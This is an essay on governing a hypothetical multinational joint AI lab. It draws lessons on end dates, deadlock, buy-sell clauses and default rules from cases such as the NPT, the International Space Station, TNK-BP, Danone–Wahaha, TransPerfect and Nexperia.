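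The loss of leverage is clearest when a review fails. Under Indonesia's proposal, the parties would have faced another decision on extending the treaty in 2020, and the nuclear powers would have had to offer something in return. Now, if a review fails, they lose only an agreed document and the treaty continues, although experts cited by Geo News think its legitimacy suffers. A dissatisfied country can still leave with three months' notice, as North Korea announced in 2003 that it would, but that is a drastic protest against slow disarmament.

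The permanent treaty also has the large advantage that governments did not have to decide on renewal during a crisis. A decision in 2020 would have fallen in the first year of the pandemic, and governments might have postponed it until after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Most of them would probably have voted to extend the NPT anyway, but even a small chance of losing it would have been alarming.

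Smaller members of a joint AI lab could face the same trade. If A asked B and C to make the lab's training mandate permanent and promised them more computing time in return, B and C should want the computing time first. The charter could make the mandate permanent only after A had provided it, and restore the end date if A later stopped doing so.

### The space station's separate end dates

The 1998 agreement behind the International Space Station has no end date. A partner can leave with a year's notice, and a dispute goes to a binding ruling only if the partners agree to one in that case. Each government decides how long to take part. The United States, Europe, Japan and Canada have committed to 2030, and Russia to 2028.

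Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested this arrangement. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, suggested that without Russia's help the station might fall on the United States or Europe. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, said Russia would leave "after 2024". Yet in the same month the American and Russian agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members, and in 2023 Russia confirmed it would stay until 2028.

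Leaving would have been hard for either side. Russian engines and cargo ships regularly raise the station's orbit, which would otherwise decay. American solar panels supply much of the Russian section's electricity, and American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way without using fuel. Engineers did not design the two sections to fly separately. Russia also had no other station for its cosmonauts, which may have influenced its decision to stay as much as the shared machinery did.

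The partners must also dispose of the station together. It weighs more than 400 tonnes, and large pieces could hit populated areas if it came down uncontrolled. In 2024 NASA gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million for a vehicle to push it into a remote part of the ocean, probably in early 2031. If Russia leaves in 2028, the others will have to keep the station in orbit for the last two years without Russian help. They have begun to prepare for this. American cargo ships can now raise the station's orbit too, so the others need Russia less and its threat to leave is less serious.

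Splitting a joint AI lab's computers among its members would create some of this interdependence, though a member with a complete copy of the weights could still manage without the others. The lab would also face the disposal problem. Someone would need to guard or delete the weights, shut down models that hospitals or ministries relied on, and pay for the work. The founders should set aside money for this at the start, because members about to leave will be reluctant to contribute.

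### The US–China science agreement

Some agreements survive a missed deadline fairly well. The United States and China signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979 and usually renewed it every five years. By August 2023, many American politicians thought it helped China acquire military technology. The two governments extended it twice, for six months each time, and it lapsed on 27 August 2024.

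In December they signed a new version, which applied for five years from the day the old one lapsed. It covered only basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also added rules on sharing data and protecting researchers. The deadline let the United States obtain narrower terms without ending the relationship.

The gap of three and a half months did little visible harm, because universities could keep working together without the agreement. Government agencies had more reason to hesitate over new projects. A joint AI lab would find a lapse harder to repair if its staff had lost permission to guard the model weights or its electricity contract had ended. Renewing the agreement retroactively would restore legal rights but could not undo a theft of the weights during the lapse.

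### How the EU removed an end date

Shortly after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the EU immobilised Russian central bank assets, which were worth about €210 billion by 2025. The sanctions behind this measure expired every six months unless all 27 governments renewed them. Hungary, which had friendlier relations with Russia than most members, could use each deadline to seek concessions. In January 2025 it delayed the renewal until the European Commission gave it assurances about energy supplies.

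The other governments also worried that if Hungary did refuse, Russia could reclaim the money and the EU would lose influence over any peace settlement. In December 2025 they adopted a new regulation on a different legal basis, Article 122 of the EU treaty, which covers economic emergencies and needs only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. The regulation keeps the assets immobilised with no fixed end date, so Hungary can no longer release them by withholding its vote.

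Critics, including Hungary's government, argued that the EU was using an economic power to avoid the unanimity rule for foreign policy. The objection has some merit, and a member of a joint AI lab would have reason to worry if the others could get around its veto by relabelling a decision. Founders who give members a veto over renewal should state whether another part of the charter can override it.

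The change secured the default but did not settle how to use the money. A week later, EU leaders failed to agree on a loan to Ukraine based on the assets and chose to borrow €90 billion instead.

### When an end date produces agreement

An end date encourages agreement if the members are better off together than apart. Suppose the example lab is worth 100 a year to its three members combined. If it ended, A could get 60 from a national programme, B 20 and C 10, for a total of 90. Renewal would give them an extra 10 to share, so they have a reason to agree on terms before the deadline. If A's programme becomes worth 75, the members would get 105 apart, and no division of 100 can give all three as much as they would get alone. Unless A sees some other benefit in staying, it will let the lab expire.

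Expiry may be reasonable if members no longer find the lab worth keeping. But a joint lab might also benefit people in countries that have no vote, by making a dangerous race less likely.

A sunset is harder to defend when it lets one member block something that is still worthwhile. C wants little development, so if training permission needs unanimous renewal, C can wait for it to expire at the end of 2028, or sell its vote as Hungary did. Renewal by a two-thirds vote would remove C's veto but not A's. The members could reduce last-minute pressure by voting a year early and allowing a single 90-day extension. They should also avoid an end date that falls in the middle of a training run.

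The length of the mandate matters because AI changes quickly. If a lab trained a new frontier model every six months, a mandate as long as New START, which lasted 15 years, would cover 30 generations of models, while a two-year mandate would cover four. Shorter mandates let members respond to new risks, but they give each member more opportunities to demand concessions.

The most important choice is what the end date applies to. New START limited the weapons the United States and Russia could deploy, so when it expired, both became free to deploy more. If a lab's permission to train expires, the lab has to stop training until the members agree again. An end date is therefore much safer on a permission than on a safeguard. The charter could let the right to start new training runs lapse every two years unless members renew it, while the duties to guard the weights, admit inspectors and report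 accidents continue for as long as any member holds a copy of the weights.

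## Shareholder deadlock in joint ventures: TNK-BP, Danone–Wahaha and court-ordered sale

A joint venture between companies often has no end date. Owners who fall out have to agree on a way to separate, unless one of them can get help from a court or tribunal. In the meantime, one owner can gain control of the business even though the votes stay tied.

### How half-and-half owners divide control

Two owners with equal shares usually set out their rights in a shareholder agreement. Each nominates the same number of directors, and both must consent to the reserved matters listed in the agreement, such as large contracts and the sale of major assets. The owners also divide the top management posts, which matter because managers keep making daily decisions even when the board cannot agree.

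The oil company TNK-BP began in 2003 with a strict version of this arrangement. BP owned half, and AAR, a consortium of four Soviet-born billionaires, owned the other half. Each side named five of the ten directors, and every board decision had to be unanimous, according to BP's *Re Joint Venture* (2003). In effect, everything that reached the board was a reserved matter. AAR chose the chairman, and BP chose the chief executive, Robert Dudley. Two of AAR's billionaires also took senior management jobs, as BP (2003) announced when the deal closed.

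### TNK-BP in 2008

The owners quarrelled mainly over how much to invest. Dudley wanted to spend heavily on projects that might pay off in five years, which left less money for dividends. The Independent reported that TNK-BP planned to invest $4 billion in 2008, up from $900 million in 2004. AAR complained that Dudley ran the company in BP's interests and passed up opportunities abroad. It demanded that he personally repay $900 million of what it called over-investment, although TNK-BP's chief operating officer said that all the shareholders had approved the spending.

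AAR boycotted board meetings, but it could not vote Dudley out without BP's consent. Pressure from the Russian authorities did more to weaken him. The security service raided TNK-BP's offices, and labour and tax inspectors opened investigations. A court order barred 148 BP specialists from working at the company, and BP withdrew them. Dudley had a valid work permit but could not renew his visa, and he left Russia in July, according to The Moscow Times' *Harried Dudley Leaves the Country* (2008). A Moscow court then disqualified him from his post for two years at the labour inspectorate's request, Upstream reported.

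AAR denied any link with the state, and it remains unclear whether it encouraged the authorities or only benefited from what they did. Either way, BP still had the right to choose the chief executive, but the person it chose could not enter the country.

Neither side was under much financial pressure to settle. Oil prices were high, and TNK-BP made $4.7 billion in the first half of 2008, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

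In September BP agreed to replace Dudley with a Russian speaker. The owners also cut their own directors to four each and added three independents. AAR's chief executive said they had previously "had no mechanism to overcome the deadlock" (*Accord Signed in TNK-BP Standoff*, The Moscow Times). But the final terms still required unanimity for large acquisitions and contracts, projects outside the business plan, and deals with the owners (BP, *Re Joint Venture*, 2009). The independents could therefore break ties only on less important questions.

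### The Rosneft deal

In January 2011 BP, by then led by Dudley, announced an alliance with Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, to exchange shares and explore the Arctic together. AAR objected that BP had promised to pursue new opportunities in Russia through TNK-BP.

AAR went to the High Court in London, which put the share swap on hold on 1 February while arbitrators heard the case, on terms both sides accepted. On 24 March the arbitrators found that the alliance broke the shareholder agreement. Their decision came less than two months after the court's order, far faster than most arbitration between states.

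While waiting for the ruling, TNK-BP's directors considered taking BP's place in the deal. *TNK-BP Board Offers No Solution in Standoff* (Amos, 2011) describes the two proposals they voted on.

| Proposal | BP's four directors | AAR's four directors | Three independents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNK-BP takes over the share swap and the exploration | against | for | for | fails |
| TNK-BP takes over only the exploration | for | against | two against | fails |

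The first proposal failed because it needed all eleven votes and got only seven. The independent directors had given an opinion on the dispute but could not settle it.

In May the arbitrators assigned the Arctic opportunity to TNK-BP and allowed the share swap only on terms that AAR accepted, according to Skadden's *BP-Rosneft Arbitration Concludes* (2011), a notice from AAR's lawyers. But Rosneft had already said that TNK-BP lacked the skills for the work. The arbitrators could stop BP from working with Rosneft but had no power to make Rosneft accept TNK-BP as a partner. The deal lapsed that month, and Rosneft chose ExxonMobil as its Arctic partner in August.

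### The sale of TNK-BP

The owners had added independent directors to TNK-BP's board to prevent deadlock, but two of the three resigned in late 2011. The board needed all three for a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, according to Neftegaz.ru, so the resignations left it deadlocked. The owners agreed on one replacement but not on the other. They did not agree to let the board work with a seat empty until November 2012, according to The Moscow Times' *AAR, BP Agree on Board* (2012), and by then they had decided to sell the company to Rosneft.

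The Moscow Times reported that BP also paid AAR $325 million that month to settle their claims, and that the two sides released each other from the promise that had blocked the Arctic deal. The sale closed in March 2013.

| Seller of half of TNK-BP | Cash from Rosneft | Rosneft shares |
|---|---|---|
| AAR | $27.73 billion | none |
| BP | $16.65 billion | 12.84% |

BP spent $4.87 billion of its cash on more Rosneft shares, which brought its stake to 19.75 percent, according to Rosneft. Before the sale, the venture had also paid BP dividends, which AAR (2011) put at $14.3 billion since 2003. A deadlocked business can be very profitable if its existing operations need no new decisions.

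AAR's exit turned out much better than BP's. AAR took cash, while BP took much of its payment in shares of a company that the Russian state controlled. In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, BP announced that it would give up those shares, and it wrote off about $24 billion.

### Danone's majority in Wahaha

Danone, the French food company, held 51 percent of its joint ventures with Wahaha, a Chinese drinks maker, so its position seemed stronger than BP's. But Wahaha's founder, Zong Qinghou, ran the ventures day to day. The partnership dated from 1996, and by 2006 it brought in 5 to 6 percent of Danone's worldwide profits, according to *Match and Mismatch* (2010), a business-school case study.

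Danone also lacked secure control of the brand. Wahaha had agreed to transfer its trademark to the main venture, but the Chinese trademark office did not approve the transfer, and the partners settled for a licence. Zong then built up companies outside the ventures that sold competing drinks under the same name. In 2006 he agreed to sell Danone a majority of these companies for almost €400 million but later regretted it, FoodBev reported.

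Starting in 2007, Danone and Wahaha fought at least 25 lawsuits and arbitrations in five countries, according to Shine's *Danone, Wahaha split*. The results depended heavily on where each case was heard.

| Forum | Result |
|---|---|
| Arbitrators in Hangzhou, Wahaha's home city | The trademark still belonged to Wahaha |
| Chinese courts | Wahaha kept winning |
| Offshore courts | Danone had the assets of companies linked to Wahaha frozen |
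| Arbitrators in Stockholm | Wahaha had broken its promises not to compete and to keep secrets |

The Hangzhou case depended on a transfer that the authorities had never approved, while the Stockholm case concerned promises in the partners' contracts, so this pattern does not prove that the Chinese judges were biased. But Danone needed a remedy in China, where the factories and customers were, and it could not get one by winning elsewhere.

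In September 2009 Danone agreed to sell its 51 percent stake in the joint ventures to its Chinese partners. The French and Chinese governments both supported the settlement, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Danone and Wahaha Group to End Joint Venture* (2009). The companies did not disclose the price, but China Briefing's *Swedish Arbitration Court Rules in Favor of Danone* gives it as $450 million. The Stockholm arbitrators ruled for Danone on the day of the settlement, too late to help resolve the dispute.

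### The manager who kept the seal

In 2018 the British chip designer Arm sold a majority of its Chinese business, Arm China, to investors and kept a minority stake. In June 2020 Arm China's board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, after an investigation found that he had not disclosed conflicts of interest (TechNode, 2022). The vote was seven to one, according to eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*.

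Wu refused to leave. He held the company seal, a stamp that makes documents official in China, and was still the registered legal representative. This let him keep acting for Arm China and made it hard for the board to register a successor. He stayed in control for almost two years, which obstructed plans by SoftBank, Arm's owner, to sell Arm's shares to the public.

The shareholders regained control in April 2022, when the Shenzhen authorities registered a new legal representative, though Wu still claimed to be in charge. Arm (2022) announced that the board had voted unanimously for the change. The company also needed a new seal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*.

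### A forced sale in Delaware

Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting, the two founders of the American translation company TransPerfect, detested each other. Elting owned 50 of the 100 shares, Shawe owned 49, and his mother owned one, which he treated as his own. The founders were the only two directors and ran the company together. They had no buy-sell clause, which would have let one owner name a price at which the other had to either buy or sell.

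The company employed more than 3,500 people and was profitable, but the founders blocked each other's decisions on pay, hiring and offices. They made no acquisitions after 2013, although acquisitions had normally supplied 16.5 to 20 percent of annual revenue. Senior staff told the court that the feud was driving employees away. Elting asked the court to sell the company.

In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, the Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian, an outsider with court-defined powers, if the shareholders are too divided to elect new directors. It can also appoint one if a split among the directors threatens the business with irreparable injury and the shareholders cannot end the split. The company does not have to be losing money. The custodian must keep the business going unless the court orders otherwise.

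*Shawe v. Elting* (Seitz, 2017), the majority opinion of Delaware's Supreme Court, describes how the lower court first appointed a custodian to mediate and, when that failed, considered three options before reaching its decision.

| Option | The court's view |
|---|---|
| Leave the founders alone | The harm would continue, and Elting was unlikely to get a fair price for half of a company that she would leave in Shawe's hands |
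| Give the custodian a deciding vote | The founders were fairly young, so the court might have to supervise them for decades |
| Sell the whole company | This was a last resort, but it would separate the founders and keep the business together |

The court chose a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it by four votes to one. Critics thought this went too far for a healthy company. A law review article, also called *Shawe v. Elting* (2018), argues that the courts interpreted irreparable harm too broadly. The majority answered that anyone who buys shares in a Delaware company accepts the court's powers over them. That is legally reasonable but uncomfortable for an owner who never expected to lose a profitable business this way.

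In February 2018 the court approved the result of an auction, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in May, according to Fox Rothschild. Shawe bought Elting's half for about $385 million. The forced sale ended the deadlock, but auctions favour the bidder who can pay, regardless of who caused the dispute, and this one left the company with the founder whose behaviour the court had criticised most.

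### Votes and physical control in a joint AI lab

BP's right to appoint, Danone's 51 percent and the seven votes at Arm China were all legally valid, but for long periods none gave its holder control of the business. A joint AI lab could have the same problem. Suppose the example lab's data centre is in B, and the director, a citizen of B, starts using it for B's projects. A and C can dismiss the director with 70 percent of the votes. But if the director holds the administrator passwords and B's police do nothing, the work will continue.

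A dismissed director could use those passwords as Wu used the seal, so founders should make sure that the lab can replace a director's credentials without the director's signature or the host's approval. They could give several officials in different countries parts of a master key, and require them to issue new credentials as soon as an independent registrar certifies the dismissal. This would lock the director out of the lab's software, but B could still seize the machines.

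The host's authorities are a greater danger to a lab than they were to these companies, because the host would probably be a member. As host, B could delay visas for A's and C's engineers and say its immigration service was only applying the rules. TNK-BP had tens of thousands of workers and reported strong results soon after it lost 148 specialists, although its managers expected the damage to show later. In a lab with a few hundred researchers, the damage might show within weeks.

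Unlike BP, states can protect themselves by signing a treaty with the host that guarantees entry for staff and limits the power of local courts and inspectors, as international organisations such as CERN do. The host could still break the treaty, but it would find the breach harder to present as routine paperwork.

Zong's parallel companies are the closest comparison to a member building its own AI programme from the lab's work. Zong needed factories, distributors and a famous brand. A member with a copy of the weights would need far less, so a promise not to compete would be harder to police.

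### No court to order a sale

A Delaware court can order the sale of a company because Delaware law creates the company and defines its shares. No court has that power over an organisation created by treaty unless the treaty grants it.

The founders could instead set up the lab as an ordinary company in a country with reliable courts and hold shares in it. A judge there could then appoint a custodian or order a sale. If that country were also a member, the other members would doubt the judge's neutrality. A judge in a neutral country could transfer the shares but could not make a member hand over computers or model weights on its own territory.

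It is also hard to imagine auctioning the lab. TransPerfect's custodian could look for the highest bidder because both founders could put a price on the business. AAR also accepted $27.73 billion to give up a company it had fought over for years. Governments would be much less willing to sell control of a frontier model to the highest bidder, and if they did, C could not outbid A.

The custodian's ordinary job would suit a joint lab better than a court-ordered sale would. A charter could name a caretaker in advance to run the lab during a deadlock, with power to pay staff, guard the model weights and keep existing models working. The Delaware court rejected a permanent tie-breaker because it could see no end to the work. A lab's charter could limit the caretaker to 90 days and bar it from starting a training run, so that neither A nor its opponents would gain much by provoking a deadlock.

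## Buy-sell clauses and why they fit a frontier AI model poorly

A caretaker can keep a deadlocked lab running but cannot resolve the dispute. Company owners who want to be able to separate without a court-ordered sale like TransPerfect's often agree on a buy-sell clause when they start the business. If they later deadlock, one buys the other out, using the clause's method for setting the price.

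### The main forms

*Shoot-Out Clauses in Partnerships and Close Corporations* (Fleischer and Schneider, 2012) describes several versions of the buy-sell clause. Each starts with a trigger, such as a failed vote on a decision listed in the agreement. Lawyers recommend a period of negotiation before the owners proceed to a buyout.

Under a shotgun clause, also known as Russian roulette, one owner names a price for a half share, and the other has a fixed time to choose whether to buy or sell at that price. The first owner has a reason to name a fair price because it may have to buy or sell, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The contract should also set a default in case the second owner doesn't reply, such as treating silence as acceptance.

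In a Texas shoot-out, the first owner offers to buy the other's share. The other must either accept or offer a higher price for the first owner's share, and the bidding can go on for many rounds. Alternatively, both owners give sealed bids to an outsider, and the higher bidder buys. (Economists often use "Texas shoot-out" to mean the shotgun clause.)

Options work in one direction only. A call option gives an owner the right to buy the other's share, and a put option gives an owner the right to sell its own share to the other. The contract usually fixes the price, or a formula for it, in advance, so neither owner can manipulate it later, but it may be badly out of date by the time an owner uses the option.

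Fleischer and Schneider also describe a version that discourages owners from using the clause lightly. After one owner triggers it, the contract's valuation procedure sets a fair price, and the other owner can choose to buy at, say, 20 percent below that price or sell at 20 percent above it. If a half share is worth 50, the owner who triggered the clause must accept 40 or pay 60, depending on what the other owner chooses.

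### Two owners who value the lab at 100 and 60

Suppose C has left the example lab, and A and B own half each. Sole ownership would be worth 100 to A and 60 to B, and each knows the other's figure. If A names a price of 30 for a half, B gets 30 by selling and also 30 by buying, since it would pay 30 for a lab it values at 60. Assume B sells, which A could ensure by naming a slightly higher price. A then owns a lab worth 100 to it and has paid 30, so it ends with 70.

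If B names the price, it can ask for 50, because A does equally well by buying or selling at that price. A buys, and each ends with 50. The last two rows of the table show what happens if one member can raise only 20.

| Who names the price | Price for a half | Buyer | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | A | 70 | 30 |
| B | 50 | A | 50 | 50 |
| A, when B can raise only 20 | 21 | A | 79 | 21 |
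| B, when A can raise only 20 | 21 | B | 21 | 39 |

In the third row, B wants to buy at 21, which would leave it with 39, but it doesn't have the money and has to sell. The fourth row is worse because A values its half share at 50 but sells it for 21, and the lab goes to the member that values it less.

American courts can restrain this kind of predatory offer, though imperfectly, according to *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009). A lab created by treaty would have no such court unless its charter provided one. The paper also reports that practitioners consider 30 to 60 days a reasonable time to raise the money, but a government that needs its parliament's approval might take longer.

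### When the owners' values are private

Naming the price helps an owner that knows what the other would pay. If each owner knows only what the stake is worth to itself, the advantage goes to the one that chooses whether to buy or sell. The economist Preston McAfee showed this in 1992, as *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2024) explains.

Suppose each owner knows only that the other's value for the whole lab is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The owner naming the price for a half then does best by naming 12.5 plus a quarter of its own value. If owner A names the price and values the lab at 100, it names 37.5. Owner B will buy if it values the lab at more than 75, so if B's value is 80, B gets the lab even though A values it more. On average, such mistakes lose 6.25 percent of the gains from separating. The owner who names the price can expect to end with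 about 27, and the owner who chooses whether to buy or sell can expect about 39.

Each owner therefore wants the other to go first. Van Essen and Wooders cite a laboratory experiment in which participants accepted significant waiting costs to avoid naming the price. The owners could thus deadlock again over who triggers the clause. Van Essen and Wooders suggest that both owners write down a price before a lottery decides whose price counts. In their model, this always gives the business to the owner who values it more.

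Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, asked more generally when a procedure can give the business to the partner who values it most while leaving every partner at least as well off, on average, as if it had kept its share. They assumed that each partner's value is private and independent of the others', and that every partner has enough money to buy. They found that such a procedure exists if no partner's share is too large. With two partners whose values are evenly spread, as in the example above, the larger share can be up to 79 percent.

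For *n* partners with evenly spread values and shares *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the condition is:

*r*₁^(n/(n−1)) + … + *r*ₙ^(n/(n−1)) ≤ n/(n+1)

With three partners, the limit on the right-hand side is 0.75. The example lab's original shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give about 0.61, so the lab would qualify. But the procedure is hard to imagine in a treaty. Large shareholders receive payment for giving up their position before bidding starts, and even a losing bidder may have to pay.

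People may not need rules as elaborate as the theory implies. Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal (2012), in *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory*, found that many participants named their true valuations. As a result, the buy-sell clause did at least as well as an auction at giving the business to the partner who valued it most.

### When one owner knows more

The assumption of independent private values fits a frontier lab poorly. Part of a model's value is the same for every member because it depends on what the model can do. The member that operates the lab usually knows most about its capabilities.

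Suppose members A and B each own half of the lab, and A operates it. Sole ownership is worth the same to both, either 40 or 160 with equal odds, and only A knows which. If B names a price of 50 for a half, A buys B's half when the lab is worth 160 and sells its own when the lab is worth 40. B gains 50 in the first case and loses 10 in the second, because it pays 50 to become sole owner of a lab worth 40. On average, B ends with 20 and A with 80, and no other price gives B a higher average.

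B does better if A has to name the price. B can toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, whatever the price. If the lab is worth 160 and A names 20 instead of the honest 80, A gets 140 if B sells and 20 if B buys. The average is 80, the same as with an honest price, so A gains nothing by lying. Brooks and colleagues show that A can reveal the true value in equilibrium, and the two owners then share the gains equally.

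That result holds only if both owners are equally able to run the business. Brooks and colleagues find that an owner who is both better informed and more capable prefers to trigger the clause and captures much more of the gain. The member state that hosts the lab's engineers would probably have both advantages.

### Why owners seldom use the clause

Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of 33 American real-estate investment trusts. All of them put buy-sell clauses in their agreements, but 82 percent said they rarely or never used them. One explanation is that an owner can hope for more from an ordinary offer. Suppose a deadlocked business is worth nothing under joint ownership and 2 under one owner. The best price an owner can name under a shotgun clause gives each side 1, while an ordinary offer to buy the other half for almost nothing, if accepted, gives the buyer nearly the full 2.

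They tested this with 116 participants. The business was worth 150 or 400 under joint ownership, and 100 more under one owner. Participants could make a shotgun offer or an ordinary one, which the other side could refuse. When both participants knew the value, more than nine in ten offers were ordinary. About 15 percent of pairs failed to separate. When the participant making the offer did not know the value and the business was worth 400, 51 percent of pairs failed to separate.

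The Danish brewer Carlsberg also avoided a shotgun clause in its Russian joint venture with the British company Scottish & Newcastle. Instead of naming a price for the venture, Carlsberg joined with Heineken to buy Scottish & Newcastle outright. Scottish & Newcastle began arbitration, alleging that Carlsberg had breached their agreement, but accepted the takeover in 2008. A member of a joint AI lab might similarly try to avoid paying for a share by hiring away the lab's staff.

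A charter could make the clause compulsory and specify who names the price. Landeo and Spier's *Judicial Resolution of Business Deadlock* (2013) reports that a shotgun offer from the better-informed owner produced a more equal division than either an offer from the other owner or an auction. In their *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (2013), either player could make the offer. Nobody did in 24 percent of cases, and the less-informed player's average payoff fell from 453 to 389.

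This second experiment had only 36 participants, so its exact figures deserve little weight. Even when the better-informed player had to name the price, only 28 percent of the outcomes were exactly equal. Still, the direction of the results agrees with the theory, and the founders can easily address the problem by requiring the operating member to name the price.

### A value that nobody can calculate

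Even the operator may have little idea what a frontier model is worth. A new training method could make the model obsolete within months, or the model could turn out to have military uses that nobody has tested.

*Dissolving an ambiguous partnership* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2023) reports an experiment on a simple version of this problem with 220 participants. Each pair shared an asset that paid €20 or nothing, depending on the colour of a marble drawn from a bag. The players did not know the mix of colours, so they could not calculate the odds. When they bargained freely, with a chat box and a five-minute limit, 32 percent of pairs failed to agree, although failure made the asset worthless to both. Earlier studies with a similar method but known odds had failure rates below 10 percent.

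A shotgun clause and an auction both forced a result, and the auction did slightly better. Each gave the asset to the player who valued it more in at most two thirds of cases. This supports having some compulsory procedure when nobody knows an asset's value, but suggests that the procedure will choose the wrong owner fairly often.

A lab's value could also change between the offer and the sale. If B has 60 days to raise the money and the lab finishes a strong new model on day 40, A's price will be far too low. B will buy if it can, and A will look for a reason to withdraw the offer. The charter could freeze new training during those 60 days, but that would let any member halt training by naming a price.

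### The seller can keep a copy

All these models of buy-sell clauses assume that a seller no longer has what it sold. An AI model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If B has ever held the complete weights, A can buy B's share and still not be the only one with a copy.

In the earlier example, A values the lab at 100 and B values it at 60. If B could also get 25 from a copy it kept, selling at a price of 30 would bring it 55, while buying would still bring it only 30. B would be willing to sell at any price above 17.5, the point at which selling (17.5 + 25) and buying (60 − 17.5) both bring it 42.5. If A knows about the copy, it can name a lower price. If it doesn't, it pays 30 and then discovers that it is competing with a copy of the model it bought.

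A lower price might compensate A for the competition, but it would not reduce the danger to anyone else. Two governments that have just fallen out would each hold the model, and thieves would have two places to steal it from. Even if B deleted every copy it had, its engineers would remember how they trained the model, which could help B build the next one.

### Who could buy, and what they would get

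Few members could afford to buy a frontier lab. Suppose the agreed price values the original example lab at €100 billion. A would need €50 billion to buy out the other two, B would need €70 billion and C €80 billion, so the member with the smallest share has to raise the most. Fleischer and Schneider note that shotgun clauses also become much more complicated with more than two owners, unless the owners fall into two clear groups.

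A legal barrier has the same effect as a lack of money. If B's law stops foreigners from owning the data centre on its soil, B can name a very low price, knowing that A cannot buy. Export controls could also prevent B from moving the lab's chips or model weights out of A's territory. B might then pay for the lab and receive its shares, but still have to apply for licences to get the chips and weights.

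The clause could also give one member control of the lab. If A buys B's 30 percent, it has 80 percent of the votes and no longer needs an ally for major decisions. Economists call the result efficient because the lab goes to the member that values it most. But A may value the lab highly because it wants military superiority, and the price does not reflect the harm to countries that had relied on B's veto.

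### How the Netherlands overrode Nexperia's owner

A buyer that obtains every licence can still lose control later. The Chinese company Wingtech had owned Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips for cars and electronics, since 2019. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked a previously unused 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that its technology and production would leave Europe.

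The next day, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of other executives. Within a week the court had put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer use those shares to control it.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which handled the final stage of production for most of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips. The Chinese business stopped following instructions from the Dutch headquarters, which then stopped sending it the silicon wafers it needed. The minister suspended his order in November, after China began allowing some exports, but the court's measures remained in place.

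A government can also undo a completed purchase. In 2022 Britain, citing national security, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of a chip factory in Wales that it had taken over the year before.

A frontier AI lab would be more sensitive than a maker of basic chips. If B bought A's half and the main data centre stood in A, A's government could then take control of the building. B might respond as China did, by withholding something A needed, leaving neither with a working lab. The risk is smaller if the buyer is also the host, but a clause that only the host can safely use gives the other members little protection.

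### Ways to divide a lab without selling it

Copying makes a sale difficult but also less necessary, because A and B can both keep the current model. The charter could give every departing member a licence to use it, so that the members would have to divide only the staff, the machines and the right to continue the project.

A licence that includes the weights leaves several governments with a powerful model and the ability to remove its safeguards. A licence to use the model on the lab's servers avoids this, but the operator could cut off the departing member. The members could reduce that risk by running the service in a neutral country under a contract that continues after a member leaves. This arrangement works better for a model that helps hospitals than for one that plans military operations, because no government would want to run its military planning on foreign computers.

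Verified deletion would make a real sale possible, but it is hard to achieve. Inspectors can watch engineers wipe a known set of drives but cannot prove that nobody made a copy earlier. Deletion is more credible if the members never held complete copies, for instance because the lab encrypted the weights and split the key, as Forethought's draft proposes. The buyer could also hold back part of the price for several years and keep it if a copy turns up, but this would deter a seller only if it valued the money more than the model.

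Computers are easier to divide because inspectors can count them. A and B could use the cake-cutting method without any cash: A would sort the lab's machines into two lots, and B would choose one. A would have to consider where the machines are, because B would not choose a lot entirely on A's soil. After the split, each member might have too few chips for a frontier training run, or need about twice as long to complete one. With three members, dividing the machines' time in proportion to the members' shares would be simpler.

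The members could also compensate a departing member without transferring its control to anyone. A put option would let B sell its share back to the lab at a price set by a fixed formula, such as B's past contributions minus wear on the equipment. If the charter contained no matching call option, A could not force B out. The lab could pay in instalments from its income, so A and C would not have to raise the whole sum at once.

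The charter would need a separate rule for B's votes. If they disappeared when B left, A could make every major decision alone, just as it could if the lab suspended B's vote. The charter could give B's votes to a neutral trustee, or raise the threshold to 75 percent after a departure so that A would still need C's support.

The formula also affects whether members try to settle their disputes. If it pays too much, B may provoke a deadlock to cash out. If it pays too little, B may stay in a lab it no longer supports and keep blocking its decisions.

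## Freeze, continue or dissolve: choosing the default for a joint AI lab

A member that stays in the lab but keeps blocking decisions can keep the default outcome in force for months. A rule that stopped or continued "development" would be hard to apply for that long, because a frontier lab does many things at once. It may be sensible to stop a new training run, but nobody would want the lab to stop guarding its model weights.

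### Separate defaults for eight activities

For each activity, the table shows what a freeze would stop and what could go wrong either way.

| Activity | What a freeze stops | Harm from freezing | Harm from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run in progress | The computation, part-way through | Expensive computers stand idle | The model may become dangerous before the members agree |
| A new run | The start of training | Rivals may pull ahead | The lab builds a model that some members opposed |
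| Post-training | Further changes to a trained model | Known faults stay in place | An old model gains new abilities |
| Internal use for AI research | Staff and AI agents using the newest model | Research slows, including safety research | The lab develops the next model without a vote |
| Service to members | Access for ministries, hospitals and firms | Services that rely on the model fail | Misuse continues |
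| Safety work | Tests and research on risks | Members learn nothing that could settle the dispute | Some tests are dangerous |
| Security | Guards, monitoring and repairs | Theft or escape of a model | Little, apart from the cost |
| Custody of weights | Nothing, unless someone deletes them | Deletion is irreversible | Whoever holds the keys keeps that power |

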